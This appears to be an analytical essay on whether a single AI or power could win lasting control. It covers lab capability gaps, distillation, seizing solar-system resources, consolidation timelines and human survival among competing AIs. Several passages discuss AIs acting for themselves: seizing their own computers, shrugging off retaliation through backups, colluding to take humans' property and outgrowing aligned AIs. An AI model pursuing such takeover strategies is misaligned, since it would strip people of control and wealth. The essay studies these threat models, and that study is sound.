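Progress is now faster, so the same lag also means a wider gap in ability. A follower four months behind trails by nearly 5 points when models improve by 14 points a year, but would trail by 2 at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year.

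Epoch AI found that from 2023 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and that every model at the frontier was American. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). The two findings are compatible. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, even though it was more than six months behind. Months are the more useful measure here, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts.

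Access to chips could change the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It suggests that the lag has stayed fairly stable because the overall difference in computing power has also stayed fairly stable, and that this difference is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

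### How much distillation explains

Followers can partly make up for their shortage of chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. Their advisory describes which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

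A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). This is good evidence that distillation is widespread, but it doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came third on one major intelligence index, owes little, if anything, to distillation and most of its success to competent work on data, algorithms and training environments. In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

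Experiments with DeepSeek's R1 give some idea of what distillation can do. These are the scores of R1 and of smaller models trained on its answers, as Epoch AI reports them:

| Model size (active parameters) | Mathematics test (MATH) | Graduate-level science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (R1 itself) | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

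The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's ability in mathematics but lost much of its ability in science, so a test of one narrow skill can make distillation look better than it is. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

According to a rough guess in Epoch's essay, distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would compete as if it had two-fifths. The essay describes the evidence as patchy. It adds that followers still have to do their own large-scale trial-and-error training, and that copying a leader's answers helps them catch up but not overtake.

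Technology also flows the other way. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. The leaders can learn from whatever their followers publish, which limits how far the followers can close the gap by copying.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that they include only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose a leader keeps each new model private for five months while a follower releases its own immediately. If the public gap is four months, the real gap is nine. If both companies waited five months, the public figure would be right. Followers that win customers by releasing open models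 probably have less reason to wait.

Withholding a model from release also prevents rivals from distilling it, while the company can still use it for research. A leader could therefore start to widen its lead through self-improvement before any public score showed it.

The evidence is weaker still for AIs that act for themselves. Customers who switch easily keep rival companies in business, but an AI that had seized its own computers might not need customers. It would also have no reason to publish its methods or sell answers that others could copy. The measured lags are most useful for estimating the first AI's head start, which might be only a few months if rival AIs came from companies that far apart.

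## Whether space goes to whoever gets there first

Waste heat would eventually stop an economy on Earth from doubling, but the rest of the solar system has far more room for growth. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times the power that people now use, so whoever controlled most of it would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a country that is temporarily ahead could seize most of that output.

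### Keeping a lead and enlarging one

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Technology will eventually reach its physical limits, the other countries will copy what they lack, and the lead will fade. But if the country claims 90% of the solar system while it is ahead, it will still have 90% of the energy and materials once everyone has the same technology, because other countries can't copy those.

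To enlarge its lead, the country would have to claim a larger share of space than it has of power on Earth. Davidson doesn't try to settle whether it could. It might, because countries differ much more in their ability to reach space than in their output. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) judges that SpaceX's Starship is the only rocket on course to carry heavy loads to orbit cheaply and often, and that its closest competitors are three to five years behind. The United States could therefore start far ahead in space with only a quarter of world output.

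### What would make the contest winner-take-all

A head start matters most if machines in space can build more machines from local materials. If two rivals start with equal equipment, the ratio of the leader's equipment to the other's is then 2 to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. The table assumes that the leader starts a year early and that both take only what nobody has claimed, until nothing is left.

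| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Leader's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 month | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |

A leader with a one-year head start would need its industry to double at least every 55 days to end up with more than 99%. Growing from the power people use now to the Sun's full output takes about 44 doublings, which is 44 years if industry doubles yearly but less than four if it doubles monthly.

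In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) illustrate how fast such an industry might grow by imagining Mercury taken apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. One square kilometre of solar panels powers the first mines, which launch material into space. Factories turn it into collectors, which beam back power for more mining. Although each batch takes five years to process and move into position, the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

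On their figures, a collector gathers enough energy in about three days to mine and launch the material for another one. The five-year delay is therefore the main limit on growth, and the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. A rival one year behind would still get about a quarter of Mercury, while a rival five years behind would get less than 1%. If the delay were one month, the doubling time would fall below two weeks, and a one-year lead would secure virtually all of Mercury. So the outcome depends mostly on how quickly automated factories can work in space, and nobody has built one there.

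A leader with slower factories might still win everything by stopping others from launching. Rockets are easy to see, and armed satellites might be able to shoot them down, though that would be an act of war. A cruder method would be to fill low orbits with debris, but this would endanger the leader's own satellites. It would also harm rockets less than satellites, because rockets pass through those orbits in minutes. A leader that had already moved its factories to Mercury would have less to lose.

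The best places could also run out long before space does. Some orbits around Earth get almost constant sunlight, and Mercury has a lot of metal close to the Sun. A complete swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance would intercept the light before it reached anyone farther out, including everyone on Earth. Its owner could decide how much light others got, even rivals who owned all the other planets.

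### Why rivals might still get a share

Other countries would probably react to this. Davidson notes that they may resist if they expect the leader to become strong enough to dominate them. A RAND report on first moves in space similarly recommends studying how each adversary would respond before assuming that going first is an advantage.

The leader's first installations would be vulnerable to attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, a missile can typically lift its payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range. A missile with a range of 1,200 km could therefore reach satellites 600 km up, if it could find and hit them. Forethought estimates that each weapon would cost tens of millions of dollars and replacing a satellite a few million, so shooting satellites down one at a time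 would cost the attacker more than the leader. A cloud of debris or a nuclear explosion could disable many satellites at once, but would also damage the attacker's own.

Mercury is much harder to attack. Spacecraft have taken years to get into orbit around it, so a rival that waited until the factories were visibly growing might arrive too late. The rival could still threaten the leader on Earth, where a country or company that mines Mercury has cities, launch pads and owners within range of nuclear missiles. An AI acting for itself might have nothing on Earth it needed to protect, so such threats would deter it less.

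The rivals could also agree on shares. Just 1% of the Sun's output is 190 billion times the power people use today, so a leader could make a very generous offer and still keep 99%. Davidson adds that the leader might be able to promise credibly not to interfere with other countries' sovereignty. But whoever accepted 1% would be permanently outmatched 99 to 1, and would need some assurance that the leader wouldn't later take that share too. AIs would face the same problem in any bargain over power, but the stakes are higher here.

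### What the law allows

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from acquiring any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. It also requires governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do there. But it doesn't settle who owns mined material. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids, and several other countries have passed similar laws. A country could therefore argue that it was entitled to use up most of Mercury without claiming to own it.

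Enforcement is weak as well. *Conflict and Controversy in the Space Domain*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, argues that the treaty's language isn't binding enough for today's technology and that there are few legal ways to stop a country from exploiting space resources. Any member can also withdraw with a year's notice.

The rules for satellites give early arrivals a more definite advantage. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, generally gives priority for the radio frequencies that satellites need to whoever files first, and later operators must avoid interfering with earlier ones. Launch deadlines make it harder to hoard frequencies. In geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator, the union also sets aside some frequencies and positions for every country, which is a modest precedent for agreed shares.

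### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to compete for orbits for running AI. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of one million satellites that would serve as data centres. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit today, according to S&P Global's *New space economy drives orbital data center push* (2026). SpaceX mentioned the goal of a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses all the energy of its star, in its application, according to an FCC (2026) notice.

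SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite, until 2035 to launch 10% of them, and until 2040 to launch them all. So it can keep its permission for nearly seven years without launching anything. At least four other American companies have similar plans, though the FCC hasn't yet approved them. Blue Origin has proposed 51,600 satellites. SpaceX's approval came with limits on its use of frequencies and safeguards against interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. Experts quoted by S&P Global caution that companies may not launch as many satellites as they apply for.

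China is competing too. Its Three-Body constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) describes the project as part of a wider Chinese military and intelligence strategy.

Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost about as much as those on the ground if launch prices fell to $100 per kilogram, from about $1,500 in May 2026. It expects orbital data centres to become competitive in three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, but doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of computing power before 2030. SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, might spend several years as the only company with cheap heavy launches. If it used that time to secure the best orbits and build up a supply chain, its advantage might outlast its lead in rockets.

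That would be a strong commercial position, but far from control of the solar system. The satellites would last about five years and nobody could repair them, so SpaceX would have to keep replacing them to keep that position. They also can't reproduce. Every chip would come from a factory on Earth, and Forethought expects chip production to limit growth more than launches do. In its fastest scenario, orbital data centres use up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, which is about one part in four quadrillion of the Sun's output.

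### Would distance split the winner?

*Paths to singleton* assumed that a singleton never turns back into rivals, but interstellar distances might cause one to split. Light crosses the solar system in hours, so one power could plausibly govern all of it. The nearest star is more than four light-years away. If a colony there rebelled, the news would take over four years to arrive. Ships sent in response at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to get there, so the rebels would have nearly 13 years to prepare.

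Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what might happen if nobody controlled the colonization of space. Colonists send out small craft, or seeds, and the first to reach a star keeps it, because enforcing property rights against craft moving at near light speed would be very hard. Each new colony grows and sends out seeds of its own. Colonies want different things, but those that pause to build something lasting fall behind. After enough generations, the frontier consists only of colonists who put speed first. Even they barely maintain their numbers, since on average just one seed per colony survives to found another. Bostrom considers preventing such a race one of the main advantages of a singleton.

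The argument depends on many generations of independent colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg think expansion might need only two or three generations. In their design, each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine, and six hours of the Sun's output is enough to send fusion-powered probes to every galaxy they could reach at 80% of the speed of light. With a 500-tonne machine, the launch would take more than 11,000 years of the Sun's output. Two or three generations leave little time for selection to change what the colonists want. An AI could also give every probe an exact copy of its goals, so distant colonies would act alike without orders. The copies' goals might still diverge, and nobody could correct them over such distances.

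Two rivals might also leave the same solar system at the same time. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that the one with more resources can then take everything, even if its advantage is small. It sends a probe to each of its rival's targets and uses its extra energy to make its probes faster. This works only if it knows the rival's plans, so the weaker side has a reason to launch early and in secret. Dust and radiation also limit how fast any probe can safely go. Once both sides reach that limit, extra energy doesn't help, and the weaker side can win some targets by luck.

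A group that launches later can still arrive first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would take 361 years by the direct route, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first collects resources from nearby stars and uses them to build faster probes. The stronger group loses only because it neglected the nearby stars, which it could have reached first.

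Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over large distances, so any rules have to be in place before the colonists lose contact. Hanson (2008) likewise argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton that already controlled the solar system would be well placed to set such rules, or to forbid colonies altogether.

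If it failed, independent colonies within reach would end the singleton under Bostrom's definition, though they might not threaten its home. Sandberg assumes that an advanced civilisation could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, which would make most invasions pointless. The new rivals would be the winner's own offshoots, so the split would not help the rivals the winner had already beaten. The split would probably also come late. In two versions of Hanson's model, colonists do best to stay at home until growth there slows, and by then the contest for the Sun's energy would probably be over.

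## How long consolidation would take

Even if one power is bound to win eventually, the contest could last anywhere from a few months to thousands of years. People who expect a winner seldom say when, but most of their arguments imply a rough timetable. These timetables vary mainly with how much faster the leader grows than its rival.

### The gap in growth rates

Suppose a leader has 60% of the world's output and its only rival has 40%. To reach 99%, the leader has to go from 1.5 times its rival's size to 99 times. That is a 66-fold change in the ratio, or about six doublings. If the gap between the two growth rates stays the same, then

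years needed = ln(66) ÷ gap = 4.19 ÷ gap

where a gap of one percentage point a year counts as 0.01. These are continuous rates, which compound at every moment, so an economy growing at 100% a year multiplies by 2.7 instead of doubling.

| Gap, in percentage points a year | What might produce it | Time from 60:40 to 99:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary difference between two national economies | 420 years |
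| 3.5 | Leader grows at the economists' median forecast for rapid AI progress, rival doesn't grow | 120 years |
| 26 | Roughly Sytsma's estimate for an economy that automates its research, compared with one that doesn't | 16 years |
| 100 | Leader grows 2.7-fold a year, rival doesn't grow | 4 years |
| 830 | Leader doubles every month, as in Davidson's one-company case, and rival doesn't grow | 6 months |

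The starting split matters much less than the size of the gap. A leader that began with 80% instead of 51% would reach 99% about 30% sooner, while the largest gap in the table is more than 800 times the smallest.

A constant gap in growth rates is a simplification. With increasing returns the gap widens, and in RAND's runs with self-reinforcing technology the leader took a median of about ten years to reach 100 to 1. If followers catch up, the gap closes and the leader may never reach that ratio. With a constant gap of one percentage point a year, the leader would have to keep outgrowing its rival for more than four centuries to reach it. By comparison, Britain's share of world manufacturing rose for about 130 years and then fell.

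Faster growth everywhere would also shorten consolidation, even if the leader's relative advantage stayed the same. Suppose the rival always grows nine-tenths as fast as the leader. If the leader grows at 3% a year, it needs about 1,400 years to reach a 99% share. If it doubles every three months, it needs 15 years. So even if Hanson is right that the whole world will speed up together, rivalry could still end within a human lifetime.

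All this concerns how long one AI would take to outgrow a rival, but a war or a merger could end the contest while the split was still 60:40. *Paths to singleton* points out that only the fastest feasible path matters, because whoever completes it can block the other paths. Someone who thinks that outgrowing the world would take 400 years, but that AIs will merge within five, should therefore expect consolidation within five years.

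### Leads that arise by luck

A lead can become overwhelming without increasing returns, or indeed any lasting advantage. Suppose two rivals start level and grow equally fast on average, but luck shifts their relative size by about 10% a year (one standard deviation), sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other. Good and bad years don't cancel out exactly, so the ratio tends to wander further from 1 to 1 as time passes. The average wait until one rival is 100 times as large as the other is

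(ln 100 ÷ yearly variation)²

which comes to about 2,100 years. If the yearly variation is 50%, the wait is only 85 years. Swings that large would be extraordinary for a national economy, but less so for a company whose fortunes depend on its latest AI model.

Copying makes this kind of drift far less likely to produce a winner. Suppose copying by itself would halve the logarithm of any lead every five years, so that a lead of 9 to 1 would shrink to 3 to 1. At 50% variation, the average wait for a winner would then rise from 85 years to more than 200,000. Even without copying, a leader that reached 100 to 1 by chance would eventually lose its lead by chance too, unless it shut its rival out while it was ahead.

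### Extrapolating from history

Several scholars have tried to estimate, from the history of past states, when the world might have a single government. Such a government would be a singleton as long as it had no rivals in space. AI plays little or no part in most of these projections.

Bostrom thinks history points to a singleton, because people have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now have regional alliances and international bodies as well. He doesn't say when a singleton would emerge. In 1978 the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated how many independent political units had existed at different times and projected the decline of the past two thousand years forward. *World State Formation* (Chase-Dunn, 1990) reports that this projection gave a single world state by about 2300.

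A simple count treats Monaco and China as equals. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, instead uses an "effective number" of states, which gives large ones more weight:

N = A² ÷ (sum of each state's area squared)

Here A is the world's land area without Antarctica. If one state had half the land and two others had a quarter each, N would be about 2.7. Taagepera estimates that 5,000 years ago N was perhaps a million, and that by 1995 it had fallen to 24. On the best-fitting curve, N halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800. Using population instead of area gives about 4300. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) get 3700 by area and 5000 by population, and warn that "projections are not predictions".

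In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the international relations scholar Alexander Wendt (2003) argues from a mechanism rather than a curve. In his account, people and groups struggle to be recognised by others, while rivalry between states makes war ever more destructive, until states can no longer settle the struggle by fighting. They pass through a society of states, a world society and a system of collective security, each responding to the instability of the last, and end with a global monopoly on legitimate organised violence. Wendt guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, though he says his argument doesn't depend on the estimate. In a draft with the same title, he guessed that it would happen within 100 years.

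Taagepera also reviews projections by two earlier researchers, Naroll and Marano.

| Projection | Method | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Past empires, assuming that some state would always be as large as the Soviet Union | Even odds by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Growth in the area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent political units | About 2300 |
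| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states, by area and population together | About 4000 |
| Wendt, 2003 | Struggle for recognition and costlier wars | 2100 to 2200, as a guess |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number, plus the area and population of the largest state | 4600 |

The predicted dates differ by more than two thousand years, so they don't deserve much confidence. A deeper problem is that empires break up. Naroll's assumption failed when the Soviet Union collapsed. Taagepera's effective number of states was only 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, and by 1995 the world had been fragmenting for seventy years. The typical large state stayed above half its greatest size for 130 years, and this figure hasn't changed in five millennia, even though empires have grown larger.

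The closest precedents for a singleton are what the political scientist David Wilkinson calls universal empires, which had conquered every serious opponent in their part of the world. Chase-Dunn reports that Wilkinson counted about 23 of them, which lasted around 200 years on average. The systems of rival states that he could date lasted about 380 years on average. Although single powers have often defeated all their regional rivals, their dominance has always ended.

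The trend is also weaker than the curves suggest. Measured by population, the effective number of states has hardly fallen since about AD 100. Much of the later growth in area came from claiming deserts, steppe and tundra, and almost no unclaimed land remains outside Antarctica. Taagepera notes that a state could now set a new size record only by gaining territory from another state.

An AI singleton might not break up as empires did. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and other security technologies could let it suppress every internal challenge. If so, the world would have to be unified only once, and the relevant date would be when an unusually large empire could first cover the whole world, which is earlier than when the *average* number of states reaches 1. Based on Taagepera's range of past fluctuations, that is very unlikely before about 2600.

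But none of these curves allows for a sudden change in how much one government can control. Taagepera finds that the largest states grew in three jumps, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. The second came after Persia learned to govern through provincial officials and relay stations, and the telegraph later helped hold together the empires of the third. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes a similar pattern in cities: one city becomes much larger than any before it, and then others catch up. AI could well cause another jump, in which case the average rate over 5,000 years would be a poor guide to the next 50 years.

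### A second transition

One AI could still become dominant after a world of many AIs seemed to have settled down. Bostrom calls this a second transition in *Superintelligence*, the first being the arrival of machine superintelligence. He imagines two projects that get through the first transition a few days apart. It happens slowly enough that the gap gives neither of them control, and both survive. Their AIs then do research thousands or millions of times as fast as people can, and one of them finds a new weapon or a much better design for an AI. If it can develop the discovery in hours, a lead of a few days is now enough to give it control.

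If the breakthrough takes two days to develop and the rival is three days behind, the leader finishes a day before the rival even starts, and has the new technology to itself for three days. If spying has cut the lag to three hours, the leader has only three hours to use it. The outcome depends on how abrupt the second transition is compared with everything else happening at the time. Bostrom notes that a generally faster world tends to make any one breakthrough less abrupt by comparison.

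He also suspects that a power with a decisive lead would be more willing to use it the second time, because it would have superintelligent advice about the consequences and might have less to fear from retaliation. A counterattack that destroyed nine-tenths of an AI's copies would be a weak deterrent if the AI could restore them from backups. This argument about retaliation is much more convincing for AIs acting for themselves than for states, whose citizens can't be restored from backups.

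A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* suggested that if a society kept sharing out its wealth among a growing population of digital minds, each might end up too poor to invest in difficult AI research. That might delay a second transition, though one government or company with savings would be enough to start it.

Each breakthrough is a new chance for somebody to take over. If the chance is 5% each time, it takes about 14 breakthroughs for a singleton to become more likely than not. That would take about 1,400 years at one breakthrough a century, or 14 years at one a year.

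For the same reason, a long period with many powers is weak evidence that the arrangement is permanent. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that no breakthrough will ever produce a winner and that each breakthrough has a 5% chance of producing one. After ten breakthroughs without a winner, they should still give the second possibility a 37% chance, because even if it were true, ten breakthroughs would pass without a winner about 60% of the time.

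Rivalry could still last indefinitely if the chance of a takeover fell quickly enough with each breakthrough. If the chance were 5% for the first breakthrough and halved with each one after that, the total chance would never reach 10%. The chance might fall like this if technology approached its physical limits, or if the rivals got better at watching each other. But foresight can also raise it. According to *Paths to singleton*, an agent that expects a chance at total control might give up short-term growth to prepare for it, though others might make the same sacrifice to stop it.

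### Calendar time and time to decide

Even if consolidation takes ten years, people may have very little time to act. If AIs think 100 times as fast as humans, they would do a thousand years of thinking in that decade, while an American voter would get two or three presidential elections. If output doubles every two years, it would double five times over the same period, which would take about 150 years at the recent growth rate.

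Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would have to handle major challenges much faster than its institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. The US government took ten years to break up AT&T, longer than the whole contest would last at the fastest rates of growth. AIs could help people decide faster, but Forethought expects some of the challenges to arrive before people have a superintelligence they can trust to handle them. If owners of obedient AIs insisted on approving every important step, their AIs would slow to human speed, and a rival that skipped the approvals would gain on them.

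Fast thinking shortens some steps much more than others. Two AIs might take an afternoon to agree to merge, then most of a year to make the chips that would enforce the agreement. People would have a chance to notice the factories and intervene, but probably not to influence the bargain. The AIs would have to trust each other until the chips were ready, which at their speed would be equivalent to most of a century.

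## Whether humans would survive the interval

Until one AI dominated the rest, humans would live among competing AIs they couldn't defeat. They might survive this interval but lose their wealth or any control over what happened next.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a world in which humans stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in the direction of civilisation. Like pensioners who can't vote, they might live well for a long time but could do nothing if the payments stopped. People could also survive with neither wealth nor control. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that an AI that enslaved humans might still provide food, education and medical care if healthy captives produced more. That would protect them only as long as the AI wanted what they produced.

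### One AI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer among many AIs than under one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it will be aligned. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would rather have those advocates than accept a 90% chance of being ruled by a misaligned AI.

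Whether this is the better bet depends on how many advocates are enough. They mention a "critical mass" without saying how large it is. The table shows the chance of reaching various thresholds if each AI's values are drawn independently.

| Share of AIs that must be aligned for people to survive | One AI | Ten AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost 0 |

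With 100 AIs, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%. That is enough if humans need a 5% share to survive, but not if they need 20%. The threshold would be low if killing everyone required the cooperation of most AIs, or if the aligned ones could pay the rest to leave people alone. It would be very high if a single hostile AI could release an engineered disease that the others couldn't stop.

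The values might not be independent either. If one training method either works for every AI or fails for every AI, then 100 AIs give people the same 10% chance as one. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs share a fate in this way, ten AIs and a 5% threshold give people a 38% chance instead of 65%. Developers already train models on their rivals' answers, which could spread flaws as well as skills. National rules do make models differ, and Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions. But AIs that disagree about politics might still agree about whether people are worth keeping. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that more varied AIs would be harder to align with a single method, so independence might lower the 10% chance for each AI.

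An aligned minority might not stay at 10% for long. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers AIs that spread faster the more resources they keep for themselves. Aligned AIs then keep their share only if somebody reliably penalises the others, for example by retiring them or refusing to buy from them. If unaligned AIs grew five percentage points a year faster because they spent nothing on people, an aligned share of 10% would shrink to 0.9% in 50 years. Aligned AIs could avoid most of this decline by using as few resources as possible to keep people alive and postponing any greater generosity.

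Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also hope that people could gain influence through coalitions, as small countries do. If two blocs of AIs each held 48% of the world's power, humans with the other 4% could decide which was stronger. But if the blocs doubled their power every year and human power stayed the same, the human share would be below 0.3% within four years. Human support would then matter only if the two blocs were almost equally powerful.

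### Laws that AIs need for themselves

People might not need AIs to be friendly if the AIs relied on property law themselves. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), Robin Hanson compares living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care mainly about whether the locals will respect their savings. If robots kept the peace among themselves using the same law they applied to people, humans could live comfortably on what they owned.

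It isn't obvious why much stronger AIs would respect that law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the idea that a creature able to take a human's property would do so if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, was worth more than whatever the human would produce with it. By this reasoning, AIs would take humans' property once they could make better use of everything.

*The case for AI property rights*, an essay from January 2026, identifies a drawback to seizing wealth that the test leaves out. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, and Alaska couldn't stop them. The essay argues that they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear being next and stop working and investing. It cites the Bolsheviks, who seized industry and crops between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, although the civil war must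 have caused some of that.

Even a weak fear of being next could be enough to deter the AIs. Suppose AIs own 99% of everything and humans own 1%. Taking the human share would make the AIs about 1% richer, so it wouldn't pay if it gave each of them more than a 1% chance of losing everything later. If humans owned half, the AIs could double their wealth, and it would take a 50% chance of ruin to deter them. In this respect, people would therefore be safer once they were relatively poor.

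AIs could, however, agree to protect only each other. If every AI were 99.5% sure that the seizures would stop at humans, each would expect to gain from taking the humans' 1%. Societies have often kept property secure for members while taking it from outsiders. The essay argues that removing the Cherokees hurt the United States because other tribes stopped trusting American treaties. That may be right, but American settlers don't seem to have stopped investing for fear that they would be next. The essay accepts that seizing everything probably did benefit the colonists in nineteenth-century Tasmania, who found no authorities to negotiate with, killed much of the Aboriginal population in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony.

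According to the essay, an "AIs only" rule is less likely if AIs arrive gradually and work alongside people in mixed organisations. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but his property is safe because the same law covers both. AIs might also hesitate to strip rights from less capable beings, since newer AIs would soon overtake them too. But a rule that protected all AIs, however outdated, would remove that worry without helping people. A gradual arrival also looks less likely than it did. The essay gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5–10% chance, but that estimate predates most of the 2026 evidence that AI research is speeding up.

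Legal rights for AIs might weaken the temptation to split into AIs on one side and people on the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law the two sides would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does, though both would be worse off than if neither attacked. If AIs could own property, make contracts and go to court, they would have something to lose in a fight. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and have no reason to fear them.

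Even if the argument from property is right, it applies only during the interval. A singleton has no other AIs around it that might be alarmed by how it treats humans. AIs about to merge also have little need for property law, so people could lose its protection shortly before consolidation was complete.

### When nobody needs human work

Most people have little property to protect and live on their wages. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, which the notes in *Superintelligence 17* summarise, Bostrom expects wages to fall to roughly the cost of a machine that can do the same job. If that machine costs $1,000 a year to run, an equally productive person can't charge more than that, which is less than $3 a day.

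The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful, according to Mohseni. Even if AI were better at everything, there would be a limited amount of it, so its owners would use it where its advantage was greatest and leave other well-paid work to people. Smith makes an exception for the case where AI's owners can turn energy into more computing, because they could then profit by outbidding people for the energy people need to live.

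Bostrom expects the owners of capital, including AI, to receive all the income, which would be enormous. A small share of it would be enough to support everyone else. If world output reached $1,000 trillion a year, 5% of it would give each of 8 billion people about $6,000 a year. But if new digital minds could also claim the payment and the number of claimants doubled every year, the payment would fall to about $6 within ten years. Requiring whoever creates a mind to provide for it would prevent this.

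Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from wages to politics and culture in their paper on gradual disempowerment. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies look after workers because they need their labour. Once AIs can fill these roles, governments and companies have less reason to look after people, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their force. The paper distinguishes two outcomes, either of which can happen without an AI trying to seize power: relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

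The process might begin before AIs replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that humans will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important decisions could drift away from what people want even while people are still involved in making them.

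*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply, objects that income from capital has to go to somebody. If AIs can't own property, it goes to humans, and if AIs earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. The reply expects power to pass to a small number of owners and officials, who would have truthful AIs to warn them and strong reasons to avoid losing control. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power, despite technically aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good argument that some humans would survive, but it gives much less reason to think the owners would go on supporting billions of people they no longer needed.

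Those people might resist this. Jedlička complains that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out public resistance, from the Luddites who smashed looms in 1811–12 to the American screenwriters who won rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to take different paths, so people in some might keep much more influence than people in others. But the looms stayed in use, and strikes work only while employers need workers, so resistance would probably have to succeed early.

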